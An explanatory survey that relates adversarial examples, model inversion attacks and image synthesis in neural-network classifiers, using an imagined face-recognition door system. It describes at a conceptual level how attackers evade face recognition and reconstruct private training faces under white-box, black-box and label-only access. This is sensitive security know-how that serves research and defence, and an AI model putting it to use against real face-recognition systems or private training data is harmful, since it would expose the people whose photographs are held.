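# How model inversion, adversarial examples and image synthesis in neural networks are related

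## The three problems and the terms needed to compare them

Adversarial examples, model inversion and optimisation-based image synthesis all involve searching for an input that makes a trained neural network respond in a chosen way, without changing the network. For an adversarial example, the goal is a small alteration that makes the network misclassify an image. For a model inversion attack, the goal is an image that reveals something about the network's private training data. For synthesis by optimisation, the goal is a picture that a person can recognise.

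One imagined system will serve as the example for all three problems. A firm has trained a network on private photographs of its 500 employees to identify who is standing at the door from a camera image. Alice and Bob are two of the employees.

### Classifiers and input gradients

A classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The firm's network turns that list into 500 scores, one for each employee, and the highest score gives the predicted label. Many classifiers add a last step, the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the outputs can serve as probabilities. How the network computes scores from pixels depends on its weights, the numbers set by training.

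A loss measures how far the output is from the right answer. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

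*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes how an attacker can run almost the same computation as in training, but keep the weights fixed and change the image. This is called input optimisation, and it normally relies on the input gradient, which is the derivative of a score or of the loss with respect to each pixel.

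The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Its input gradient is the list of weights. If the weight for some pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02. In a deep network, the relation between pixels and score is nonlinear, so the gradient differs from image to image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the gradient gives only a linear approximation, which holds near the image where it is computed. Most searches therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. The gradient is also informative without a search. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the saliency map, which plots the gradient's size at each pixel to show where a small change would most alter the prediction.

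### What each search is given and what it looks for

**Adversarial examples.** The attacker has a photograph x of Alice that the network labels correctly, and a limit ε on how far the photograph may change. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a pattern of small additions to the pixels, that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise loss(x + δ, Alice) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars denote a norm, which is a measure of size. Under the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, while under the Euclidean norm, the limit applies to the distance between the two images. The attack succeeds if the network no longer labels the image "Alice" although a person still sees Alice. In a targeted attack, the network must also assign a particular wrong label, such as "Bob".

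The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, moving every pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and, after each one, pulls any pixel that has gone beyond the limit back to it. Mądry and colleagues used a linear model to show how such small changes can matter. In a linear model, the one-step attack shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be very large with 150,528 inputs.

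Some attacks on face recognition use visible changes. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes how Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition by the software or pass for someone else. A person can still recognise the wearer despite the frames, so the attack meets the same test of success.

**Model inversion attacks.** Here the attacker has no photograph of Alice. The attacker has some form of access to the classifier, which in this setting is called the target model, and knows that one of its classes is Alice. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, defined the goal as recovering a representative point of the training data for a chosen class, which for a face classifier means a picture of that person's face. They expressed "representative"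 as a margin to maximise:

margin(x) = score for Alice − highest score for anyone else

They also assumed that an attacker who knows the network's task can collect public photographs of other people's faces. These photographs supply an image prior, which is anything that steers the search towards natural-looking pictures. Without a prior, a search over raw pixels easily stops at an image that has a high margin but shows nothing meaningful.

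The attack succeeds if the result looks like Alice. Almost all recent studies measure this with an evaluation model, a second classifier trained on the same private photographs. They report attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that the evaluation model assigns to the intended person. Some reconstructions count as successes without resembling that person, and *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) calls these false positives.

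**Synthesis by optimisation.** The person running the search has a classifier and a class, and wants a picture that shows what the class looks like. There need be no secret and no opponent. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and used gradient steps to solve

maximise score(x) − λ‖x‖²

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values and λ sets how much that penalty counts. They maximised the raw score and avoided the softmax probability, because a search can raise a probability by pushing down the scores of all the other classes, without adding anything that belongs to the wanted one. When they tried the probability, the pictures were less clear. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, added a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Their reason was that a classifier's behaviour is essentially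 unspecified for images unlike the natural ones in its training set. Success is a matter of whether a person looking at the result can recognise the class.

On the firm's network, synthesis for the class "Alice" and a model inversion attack on Alice can be the same computation with different criteria for success. A clear picture of a face with some of her features could satisfy someone who wants to know what the network has learned, but it counts as a privacy breach only if it resembles Alice herself.

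Synthesis by optimisation also differs from sampling a generative model, which is how most current image generators work. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, includes a generator, a network that turns a short vector of random numbers (the latent code) into an image. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Both kinds of model are trained to produce images and need only new random numbers to make another, whereas a classifier is trained only to sort images, so producing one from it requires a search. Model inversion usually combines the two approaches. Kahla and colleagues, for example, trained a GAN on the public faces and searched over its latent codes, so that every candidate was an image the generator could make.

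### Type I and Type II adversarial examples

The adversarial example just described has a counterpart in which the image changes a great deal and the network's answer stays the same. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, defined the two together by comparing the network with an ideal judge, for instance a group of human annotators. Write f for the network's answer, h for the judge's answer, x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. Both start out in agreement on x. Then:

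Type II: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and h(x′) = h(x)

Type I: f(x′) = f(x) and h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Type I and Type II attacks are named after the statistical errors they cause. If "this is Alice" is the positive answer, a Type II attack produces a photograph of Alice that the network rejects, which is a false negative. A Type I attack turns her photograph into a picture of somebody else that the network still accepts as Alice, which is a false positive. Used alone, "adversarial example" nearly always means Type II. Tang and colleagues argued that this leaves out half of the problem, since a network that answered "Alice" to every image would never produce a false negative but would be useless for controlling access.

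Tang and colleagues illustrated the difference with a classifier of handwritten digits that was right on 98.64% of test images. A Type II attack changed a "3" slightly, so that it still looked like a "3" but the classifier labelled it "8". A Type I attack made a larger change that turned the "3" into a real "8", which the classifier still labelled "3". A Type II attack can also produce an "8" that the classifier labels "3", but Tang and colleagues pointed out that it has to start from a different image, a genuine "8". Their definitions concern a change from a given x to x′, and on that reading the two attacks expose different faults.

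They illustrate the faults with a toy example. Suppose the judge sorts objects by features 1 and 2, while the network has learned to sort them by features 1 and 3 and makes no mistakes on the training data. Changing feature 3 changes the network's answer but not the judge's, which gives a Type II example. Changing feature 2 changes the judge's answer but not the network's, which gives a Type I example. The network uses a feature it does not need and ignores one it does, and a defence that removes the first fault may have no effect on the second.

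The ideal judge is not available while a search is running, so attackers need a substitute. Type II attacks use the bound ε, assuming that a small enough change never alters what a person sees. For Type I, *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) states the task as making x′ as distant from x as possible while keeping the network's output the same. Distance is a weaker substitute here, because a photograph of Alice in different light or against another wall can be far from the original pixel by pixel and still show Alice.

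### Four meanings of "inversion"

The word "inversion" has at least four uses in this literature, and confusing them makes some results sound stronger than they are.

The first problem is recovering an image from its internal representation, the list of numbers that some layer of the network computes from it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how much of an image one can rebuild from this representation. Their method searches for an image whose representation is as close as possible to the original's. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to rebuild the image and found that even the predicted class probabilities were enough to recover colours and rough contours. At the firm's door, this would mean using the numbers inside the network to rebuild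 the picture that the camera has just taken, which need not have been in the training set.

A model inversion attack, by contrast, starts from a class label and seeks a representative of the class. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) calls this "training class inference" and uses "data reconstruction" for rebuilding an input from its prediction vector. The field often uses looser language. Kahla and colleagues, for example, write in their abstract of reconstructing private training data, although their formal goal is the representative point. NIST states that model inversion yields images semantically similar to those in the training set and cannot directly reconstruct the training data.

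Recovering an exact training example is a separate and harder aim. The attacker would have to recover one of the photographs of Alice that the firm used, with its particular pose and background. NIST cites work by Haim and colleagues, who reconstructed training data from the weights of a two-class classifier, and by Balle and colleagues, whose attacker already knows every other training example.

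In the remaining use the network is an image generator, and there need be nothing secret to find. GAN inversion, as Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, define it, takes a given image and finds the latent code from which the generator will reproduce it. The formula in the survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Image Inversion*, is

minimise L(G(z), x₀) over z

where x₀ is the given image, G the generator, z the latent code and L a measure of the difference between two images. For a diffusion model the unknown is the starting noise. People do this mainly to edit photographs: once they have the code for a portrait, they can change the code and generate an altered version.

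### Levels of access

The method used for these searches depends on how much access the searcher has to the network. With white-box access, they have all the weights and can compute the input gradient exactly. Synthesis by optimisation normally uses white-box access, since the person running it usually has the network. In the model inversion literature, black-box access means that attackers can submit images and read the confidence scores. With label-only access, they see only the predicted label.

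NIST defines white-box and black-box attacks somewhat differently. Its black-box category includes both attacks that use the model's scores ("score-based") and attacks that use only its labels ("decision-based"). Its white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model. A model inversion attacker who knew the training data would have nothing left to discover, so in model inversion research "white-box" means that the attacker knows the model but not the training data.

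An attacker without access to the gradient can use the model's scores instead, but this takes many queries. One way is to make small changes to the image and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. *Breaking the Black-Box* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2024) attacks face classifiers without estimating a gradient. It uses an evolutionary algorithm that generates faces from a batch of latent codes, measures the target model's confidence in each face, and draws the next batch from around the codes that did best.

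An attacker who sees only labels can tell whether an image is inside the class, but not how well it fits. Kahla and colleagues start from a latent code whose image the target model already labels "Alice" and test points on a small sphere around it. If some of those points get another label, the search moves away from their average direction. If all of them are labelled "Alice", the sphere grows. The attack ends when no larger sphere fits inside the class, and it returns the code furthest inside.

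## The shared objective and what it does and does not show

One formula covers the searches in all three problems, at any level of access. Let x be the image, f the trained network with its weights fixed, and t the output that the searcher wants. The task is then:

minimise L(f(x), t) + R(x) over all x in C

Here L is the loss relative to t. R is the prior term, which is larger for images the searcher considers less plausible or less acceptable, and C is the set of images the search may return. In *IMAGINE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) used an ordinary classifier and the sum of L and R to generate variations on a single photograph. They treated adversarial attacks and class visualisation as two uses of the same kind of search, with different starting points and constraints.

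For the firm's door camera, the parts of the formula are as follows:

| | Adversarial example | Model inversion attack | Synthesis by optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target t | Any label except "Alice", or a chosen one such as "Bob" | "Alice" | "Alice" |
| Starting point | A photograph of Alice | Random latent codes | A blank image or noise |
| Allowed set C | Images within ε of the photograph | Images that the generator can make | All images |
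| Prior term R | None, or a price on distance from the photograph | A penalty on unrealistic faces | A penalty on extreme pixels or abrupt differences |
| Success test | The network changes its answer and a person does not | The result looks like the real Alice | A person recognises the class |

The distance from the original photograph can appear in either C or R. An attack with a fixed limit ε has it in C. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) instead looks for the smallest change r that makes the network give a chosen label l, and approximates this by the problem

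minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

where c is the price of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the reason for the substitution: the version with a strict requirement on the label can be very difficult to solve. Attackers therefore try different values of c and look for the one that gives the closest successful image. The substitution would be exact if the loss were convex, which rules out separate valleys where a search can get stuck, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

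For model inversion, the survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) gives the formula as a search over latent codes z:

minimise L_identity(f(G(z)), t) + λ L_prior(z) over z

G is the generator, and λ sets the weight of the prior. The attack in *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) has this form. Its identity loss is the target model's cross-entropy for the person the attack aims to reconstruct. Its prior loss comes from the discriminator, the second network in a GAN, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Zhang and colleagues weighted the identity loss 100 times as heavily as the prior loss, ran 1,500 steps from each of five random codes, and kept the result with the lowest identity loss. The generator also acts as an image prior, because it limits which images the search can reach.

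### Two gradients from Bayes' rule

The formula has a probabilistic reading, in which the search looks for the most probable image given a label. For an image x and a label y, Bayes' rule is

p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x) / p(y)

Here p(x) is the probability of the image before anyone knows its label, p(y | x) is the probability of the label given the image, and p(y) is how common the label is. A softmax classifier estimates p(y | x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

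log p(x | y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x) − log p(y)

The last term does not depend on the image, so its derivative with respect to x is zero. This leaves

gradient of log p(x | y) = gradient of log p(x) + gradient of log p(y | x)

The first term on the right points towards images that are more common in general, and the second is the classifier's input gradient. If L is the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), and R is −log p(x), then minimising L + R is the same as maximising p(x | y). A penalty of λ‖x‖² corresponds to a Gaussian p(x) centred on the blank image. A hard limit corresponds to a p(x) that is constant inside C and zero outside it.

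Research on model inversion started from this rule. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, describe an earlier attack on a linear model that suggests doses of the drug warfarin. The attacker knows everything about a patient, including the dose, except one genetic marker. For each possible value of the marker, the attacker multiplies its prior probability by the probability of the known dose, and picks the value with the largest product. This is practical only when there are few values to try. The face images in their experiments had about 10,304 pixels, so instead of trying every value they used gradient descent to look for the input that maximised the classifier's confidence.

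The derivation is exact for the true probabilities, but Bayes' rule does not correct errors in a network's estimate of p(y | x) on images unlike its training data. In practice, the prior therefore has to express which images are common and also keep the search among images on which the classifier's estimate is usable.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, turned the two gradients into a general procedure for generating images. Each step adds three terms to the current image:

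new x = x + w₁ · gradient of log p(x) + w₂ · gradient of log p(y | x) + noise of size w₃

The first term moves the image towards a generic natural image of any class. The second moves it towards an image that the classifier assigns more confidently to the wanted class. The noise makes the results more varied. The rule comes from Langevin sampling, which draws random samples from a distribution by following the gradient of its log-probability and adding noise. The original method ties the amount of noise to the step size, but Nguyen and colleagues set the three weights separately because this worked better in their experiments. They accepted that the samples would then come from a slightly different distribution.

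They also used the rule to reinterpret earlier methods. With weights of (0, 1, 0), the search follows only the classifier. They identified this setting with adversarial examples and "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but the network classifies with high confidence. With weights of (λ, 1, 0) and a Gaussian prior, the rule becomes gradient ascent with a penalty on large pixel values, much as Simonyan and colleagues used. Neither setting includes noise, so different runs tend to converge on the same picture or a few pictures.

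To estimate the prior's gradient, Nguyen and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that takes a noisy image and returns a cleaner one. The difference between its output and its input, divided by the variance of the noise, approximates the gradient of log p(x). This worked poorly when applied directly to pixels, because the autoencoder was a weak model of natural images and the search was slow to move from one kind of picture to another. They got better results by searching over the codes of a generator and using an autoencoder over those codes as the prior. The version with the best images had weights of 10⁻⁵ for the prior, 1 for the class and 10⁻¹⁷ for the noise. The search depended on prior knowledge more than the weight of 10⁻⁵ suggests, since the generator already favoured realistic images. Raising the prior's weight made the pictures more generic and less specific to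 the class.

### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

At each denoising step, a diffusion model draws a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian whose mean it has predicted. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered this process with a classifier that they had trained on noisy images. For a noisy image xₜ, the direction of the update again has two parts:

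gradient of log p(xₜ) + gradient of log p(y | xₜ)

The diffusion model supplies the first part, and the classifier supplies the second. In this algorithm, the classifier's gradient g shifts the mean of the next Gaussian from μ to μ + sΣg, where Σ is the variance of that step and s is a scale factor.

If both networks were exact and the steps small enough, s = 1 would follow Bayes' rule. When Dhariwal and Nichol tried s = 1 with a diffusion model that had no information about classes, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the wanted class, but the images did not look like that class. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100% and produced images that did show the class, such as convincing corgis at s = 10. Multiplying the gradient by s amounts to replacing p(y | x) with p(y | x)ˢ, which gives more weight to images for which the classifier assigns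 class y a high probability. Larger scales also made the images less diverse. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, going from s = 1 to s = 10 raised precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, from 0.56 to 0.76, but lowered recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, from 0.65 to 0.44.

Sources differ on how close this comes to an adversarial attack. According to *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), the sampling can be interpreted as an attempt to confuse the classifier with a gradient-based attack. *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's term the "adversarial gradient". Dhariwal and Nichol, however, reported increasing the scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. These statements are compatible because the classifier's term has the same form as the gradient in an attack,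 while the diffusion model's term keeps moving the image towards natural ones. The classifier and a human viewer disagreed about the images at s = 1, and strengthening the classifier's gradient reduced the disagreement. That would be hard to explain if following the gradient could only mislead the classifier.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* combines the estimates of two diffusion models, one with class information and one without, and also obtains samples of very high fidelity. The gain in quality therefore does not depend on a classifier either.

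### An illustration with two coordinates

A made-up example with two numbers in place of 150,528 pixels shows what the gradient and the prior each contribute. Suppose that images of Alice cluster around the mean m = (1, 0.1) and images of Bob around −m = (−1, −0.1), with equally many of each. Both clusters are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.05 in the second (variances of 1 and 0.0025). The first coordinate has larger values and is easy to see, while the second is faint. But the second distinguishes Alice from Bob better, because its class means lie two standard deviations from the midpoint, while those of the first lie only one away.

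The best possible classifier for these data uses the log-odds, the logarithm of p(Alice | x) / p(Bob | x), which works out as

score(x) = 2x₁ + 80x₂

Each weight is twice Alice's mean divided by the variance, which gives 2 × 1 / 1 = 2 for the first coordinate and 2 × 0.1 / 0.0025 = 80 for the second. A positive score means Alice. The rule is right about 98.7% of the time, and its input gradient is (2, 80) everywhere.

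At Bob's mean, (−1, −0.1), the score is −2 − 8 = −10. The shortest path to the boundary follows the gradient and has length 10 / √(2² + 80²), or about 0.125. This step is (0.003, 0.125), almost all of it in the second coordinate, and is about a sixteenth as long as the distance between the two means. A person who judges by the first coordinate sees practically no change and still says "Bob". The example depends on this assumption about the person, because the classifier's probabilities are correct at every point and it differs from the person only in using a coordinate that the person overlooks.

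If the search continues in the same direction, the score rises without limit. After a distance of 1, the point is about (−0.975, 0.9) and the score is 70, seven times the score at Alice's mean. The result is worthless as a picture of Alice, because the first coordinate is still close to Bob's and the second is 16 standard deviations from Alice's.

A penalty on the size of x limits how far the search goes but does not change its direction. Maximising score(x) − λ‖x‖² gives the point (1/λ, 40/λ). Its second coordinate is 40 times the first for any λ, whereas at Alice's mean the second coordinate is a tenth of the first.

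If p(x) is the actual mixture of the two clusters, maximising log p(x) + log p(Alice | x) is the same, by Bayes' rule, as maximising the density of Alice's own cluster, so the search ends at her mean, (1, 0.1). The prior has almost no effect on the first small step, because Bob's mean is a peak of p(x) and the gradient of log p(x) is close to zero there. Later, the prior stops the second coordinate near 0.1 while the first moves slowly from −1 to 1.

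Multiplying the gradient by the variances of the data gives (2 × 1, 80 × 0.0025) = (2, 0.2), which is exactly 2m, so adding it to Bob's mean also produces Alice's. The same gradient therefore yields either a faint perturbation or a complete change of identity, depending on whether the step is scaled by how much each coordinate normally varies. The shift Σg in classifier guidance has a similar form, although Σ there is the variance of one denoising step rather than of the data. The exact result depends on both clusters being Gaussian with the same variances. Real images are not distributed so simply, and a deep network's gradient changes from one image to the next.

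### Why many inputs share one output

In the two-coordinate example, Alice's mean has a score of 10, but so does every other point on the line 2x₁ + 80x₂ = 10. One of them is (−39, 1.1), which is 40 standard deviations from her mean in the first coordinate and 20 in the second. Nobody could tell from the score alone which point the classifier received.

The firm's network has 150,528 inputs and 500 scores. Near any photograph where the network is smooth, to a first approximation, at most 500 independent directions of change affect the scores. In the other directions, of which there are at least 150,028, a small enough change has almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues call the inversion of such a network ill-posed, the usual term for a problem whose data do not determine a single stable answer.

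Weber (2021), in *Exploiting the Hidden Tasks of GANs*, explains adversarial examples by this many-to-one relation. Weber defines the generalised inverse of an output y* as the set of all inputs x for which f(x) = y*. The search for a member of this set starts with a guess and takes gradient steps that bring f(x) closer to y*. Weber notes that a search from a random guess often ends at an image that looks almost the same as the guess but gives almost exactly the wanted output. Weber treats adversarial examples as such local, spurious "inverses". Extra terms in the objective, such as a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, steer the search away from them. Weber calls the image that a regularised step of this kind produces an "inverse example".

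The many-to-one relation explains how an image can produce the target output without looking right to a person, but not why a spurious inverse lies so close to the starting point. A function can send many inputs to each output and still change slowly, so that reaching a different output would require a large change to the input. There must also be directions in which the output changes steeply. In the two-coordinate example, the output changes steeply along a coordinate that hardly varies in the data, because that coordinate has a weight of 80.

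Weber mainly aimed to explain how GANs learn, and showed that a training step for the generator is equivalent to two operations. The first moves the generated image so that the discriminator's output is closer to "real", and the second adjusts the generator's weights to reproduce the moved image, with squared error as the loss. For plain gradient descent, the equivalence is exact if the two step sizes multiply to the usual one. Separating the operations also allows new settings. In a small test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with only ten passes through the data, the best setting averaged a Fréchet Inception Distance of 63.2 over five runs, compared with 72.4 for standard training. This measure compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. The equivalence does not depend on this result. Because the first operation uses the discriminator's input gradient, the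 GAN generators that serve as image priors in model inversion have themselves learned from input gradients.

### Whether the common form is more than notation

One can object that the formula is too general to establish any relationship. It also describes sharpening a blurred photograph, which means finding an image x whose blurred version f(x) matches the photograph t, with a prior term R to choose among the candidates. Computing a medical scan from X-ray measurements has the same form, and Bayes' rule applies to both. The formula also rules nothing out, because one can make any image the solution by choosing an R that penalises all the others.

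Zhang and colleagues recognised that their attack resembles feature visualisation, but described visualisation as an "orthogonal" line of work. They also distinguished the attack from inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture with any plausible pixels, because the attack has to produce pixels that belong to a specific person.

The objection is correct about the formula alone, so the relationship between the three problems has to come from f. When someone sharpens a photograph, f is a known blurring process. In the three problems here, f is learned from a finite set of images, and its behaviour on other images may have little to do with what people see. If the same peculiarities of f affect all three searches, the searches should share failures, some remedies should work in more than one area, and some changes to the classifier should alter the results of all three predictably.

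These methods share several failures, but some are only weak evidence that the methods are related. Nguyen and colleagues linked fooling images to the absence of a prior, and Zhang and colleagues warned that a search over unconstrained pixels may produce features with no recognisable content. Fooling images returned when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier in their system with an image-captioning network, which gave high scores to the intended captions for some unrecognisable images. Sharpening a photograph without a prior can also produce a useless image that matches the data. However, sharpening has no counterpart to the Type II adversarial example, because blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so a small change to the sharp image can cause only a small change to the blurred one. A classifier can greatly amplify a small change, and this amplification is a property of the trained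 network that any search along its gradient will encounter.

The same reservation applies to remedies. An image prior helps with almost any image reconstruction problem, and Zhang and colleagues took some of their training strategies from inpainting. The choice of loss is more informative, because it concerns the softmax step of a classifier. Simonyan and colleagues had preferred the raw class score to the softmax probability for synthesis. *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) replaced the cross-entropy loss used in the leading model inversion attacks with the raw score, and reported significantly better reconstruction of private training data.

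Nguyen and colleagues had reached a different conclusion for synthesis. The gradient of the softmax probability includes the probability itself as a factor, so it nearly vanishes when the search starts far from the wanted class. They suspected that this, rather than the scores of the other classes, had caused the earlier poor results. They recommended the logarithm of the probability, which is the term in Bayes' rule and equals minus the cross-entropy. Researchers in both areas thus had trouble with the softmax but chose different solutions. One possible reason is that the gradient of the log-probability fades once the classifier is almost certain, while that of the raw score need not. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient of the log-probability is (2, 80) multiplied by the probability of Bob, while the gradient of the raw score is always (2, 80). This gives an attacker a reason to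 prefer the raw score when refining a face that the classifier has already accepted.

Predictions about changes to the classifier are the most demanding test. In a linear example of Weber's, the discriminator's weights tend towards a weighted difference between the class means, so a gradient step moves the image away from the generated data and towards the real data. On the data for Alice and Bob, a classifier with weights in the direction of 2m has the score 2x₁ + 0.2x₂. It is right only about 84% of the time, but the shortest step from Bob's mean to the boundary grows from 0.125 to about 1.0, and the gradient points straight at Alice's mean. This one change makes the attack harder and the synthesised picture better. Dhariwal and Nichol cite work in which a robust image classifier served as a generative model on its own, as one would expect if real networks behave similarly.

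Zhang and colleagues used Bayes' rule to derive a prediction about privacy. They measured the predictive power of a face under a model by how much including the face in the input raises the log-probability of the right label, on average. They assumed that the attacker has a good estimate, p(x), of how common each face is, so the best available guess about the private faces is proportional to p(x) times the model's p(y | x). Taking logarithms shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this guess and the true distribution is a constant minus the predictive power. A more predictive model thus gives the attacker a more accurate guess. The theorem does not guarantee a recognisable portrait, because it concerns an entire distribution of faces and an attack usually returns one image. The principle also applies beyond neural networks, since a more informative measurement improves the solution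 to any inverse problem. Here, though, the measurement is the firm's own classifier, and the purpose of training is normally to make it more accurate.

### What the formula leaves out

The three problems differ most in their tests for success, which are not part of the formula. A computer can evaluate L, R and C during the search, but whether the result succeeds depends on human judgement or on facts about the world. A picture from the firm's network can therefore succeed as synthesis and fail as a model inversion attack, even though its objective value is the same in both cases.

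Fredrikson and colleagues asked online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to use the reconstructed images to pick the target person out of a line-up. With images recovered from a simple softmax classifier, workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled were right close to 95% of the time. They did worse with images from the two other networks, but still much better than guessing. The classifier's confidence could not have shown that people would recognise the target, because the attack had already maximised it.

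In model inversion, unlike in synthesis, it also matters whether the shape of a nose comes from the target model or from the image prior, because only what comes from the target model can be a leak. Zhang and colleagues kept the people in their public photographs separate from those in the private set, so that the generator could learn about faces in general without learning about the targets. Even so, a realistic face is weak evidence of a leak if the generator produces realistic faces anyway. Improving R can therefore help synthesis but make the result of an attack harder to interpret.

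The formula also omits the starting point, which can determine the result when the loss has many local minima. A short search that starts from a photograph of Bob will probably end at that photograph with a faint pattern added. A search that starts from random codes may end at a very different image with the same label.

The solution to the formula is a single image, while p(x | y) describes a distribution over images, and the most probable image need not be typical. If 150,528 pixels varied independently around their means with Gaussian noise, the mean image would be the most probable one, but nearly every sample would lie about 388 standard deviations from it. When Nguyen and colleagues reproduced an earlier method that maximised a class score without a learned prior over its codes, different starting points led to much the same picture. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, this was a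 close-up of one plant against a green background, although real photographs of cardoons vary a good deal. Such a result may be enough for an attacker who wants one representative face, but producing a varied set of pictures requires sampling. Recovering the exact training photographs may require a different equation, one that describes how those photographs determined the weights.

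## Recognisable images from an ordinary classifier

Searching for an image by following only a classifier's gradient usually produces noise, but researchers have obtained recognisable pictures from the same classifiers without retraining them. Most of their methods use a hand-designed image prior, such as a preference for smooth pictures, instead of a trained generator. The results are easier to interpret because no generator could have supplied the features of a face like Alice's.

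### Smoothness, jitter and rescaled frequencies

The noise consists largely of high-frequency patterns, which repeat many times across the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, traced part of it to the way networks shrink an image as they process it. Some layers merge neighbouring values, and others apply their filters only at every second or third position. The gradient picks up checkerboard patterns as it passes back through these layers, and the search adds the patterns to the image. Olah and colleagues did not consider this a full explanation.

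One remedy is to suppress high frequencies. Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels does this directly. Blurring the picture after every step has a similar effect because it acts as a frequency-dependent penalty. Both methods also weaken the edges that a picture needs, because edges are high-frequency features.

Another remedy is jitter, which moves the picture by a few random pixels before each step. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions may raise the score in one position and lower it in the next, but a beak remains recognisable after a small shift. Olah and colleagues combined jitter of up to 16 pixels with small changes of scale and rotations of up to five degrees, and ran each search for 2,560 steps.

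Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, so a search can adjust the waves instead of adjusting the pixels directly. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, which slows the growth of high frequencies. This technique, called preconditioning, changes the direction of steepest ascent but not which images score best. If the search could end at many local optima, preconditioning can change which one it reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their preconditioner did this or only made the search faster. Their searches had not converged, because the results kept improving with more steps, but the preconditioner reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other prior. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also optimises images in the frequency domain, and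 suggests that this may change which solutions the search tends towards.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that rescaling the frequencies was not enough for some newer networks. They tested it on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of square patches. Averaged over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the resulting pictures had much more energy at high frequencies than real photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

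Each wave has a strength, called its magnitude, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Instead of the rescaling, Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, fixes all the magnitudes at averages from real photographs and changes only the phases during the search, because people recognise objects mainly from phase. The search also uses random crops and added noise. Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on six other classifiers, which assigned them to the intended class more often than pictures made with the older method. In one comparison the rates were 96% and 52%.

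They also tested whether the pictures helped people understand a network. The 174 participants had to predict which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would activate an output unit more strongly. Those who had seen MACO's pictures of what activates the unit did better than those who had seen the older kind. Seeing the older pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing none.

### Statistics stored during training

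Some networks contain a record of their training data that can serve as a prior. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer and stores a running mean and variance for each channel. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, added a penalty for departing from these stored values:

R(x) = sum over layers of ‖mean(x) − stored mean‖ + ‖variance(x) − stored variance‖

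Here mean(x) and variance(x) are the mean and variance of the activations that a batch of synthesised images produces. The images therefore have to match the training data's activation statistics at many levels of the network as well as produce the right label. Yin and colleagues called this method DeepInversion.

Yin and colleagues tested the images by using them to train a second network, the "student", to imitate the first. The first network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and was right on 95.42% of test images. A student trained on images optimised only for their label reached 13.61%, little better than guessing. Penalties on abrupt differences and extreme pixels raised this to 29.98%, and the stored statistics raised it to 91.43%. An extra term that favoured images on which the two networks disagreed raised it to 93.26%. In the examples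 shown, the first network correctly classified the images from every version of the search, so its classifications did not indicate how useful an image would be for training the student.

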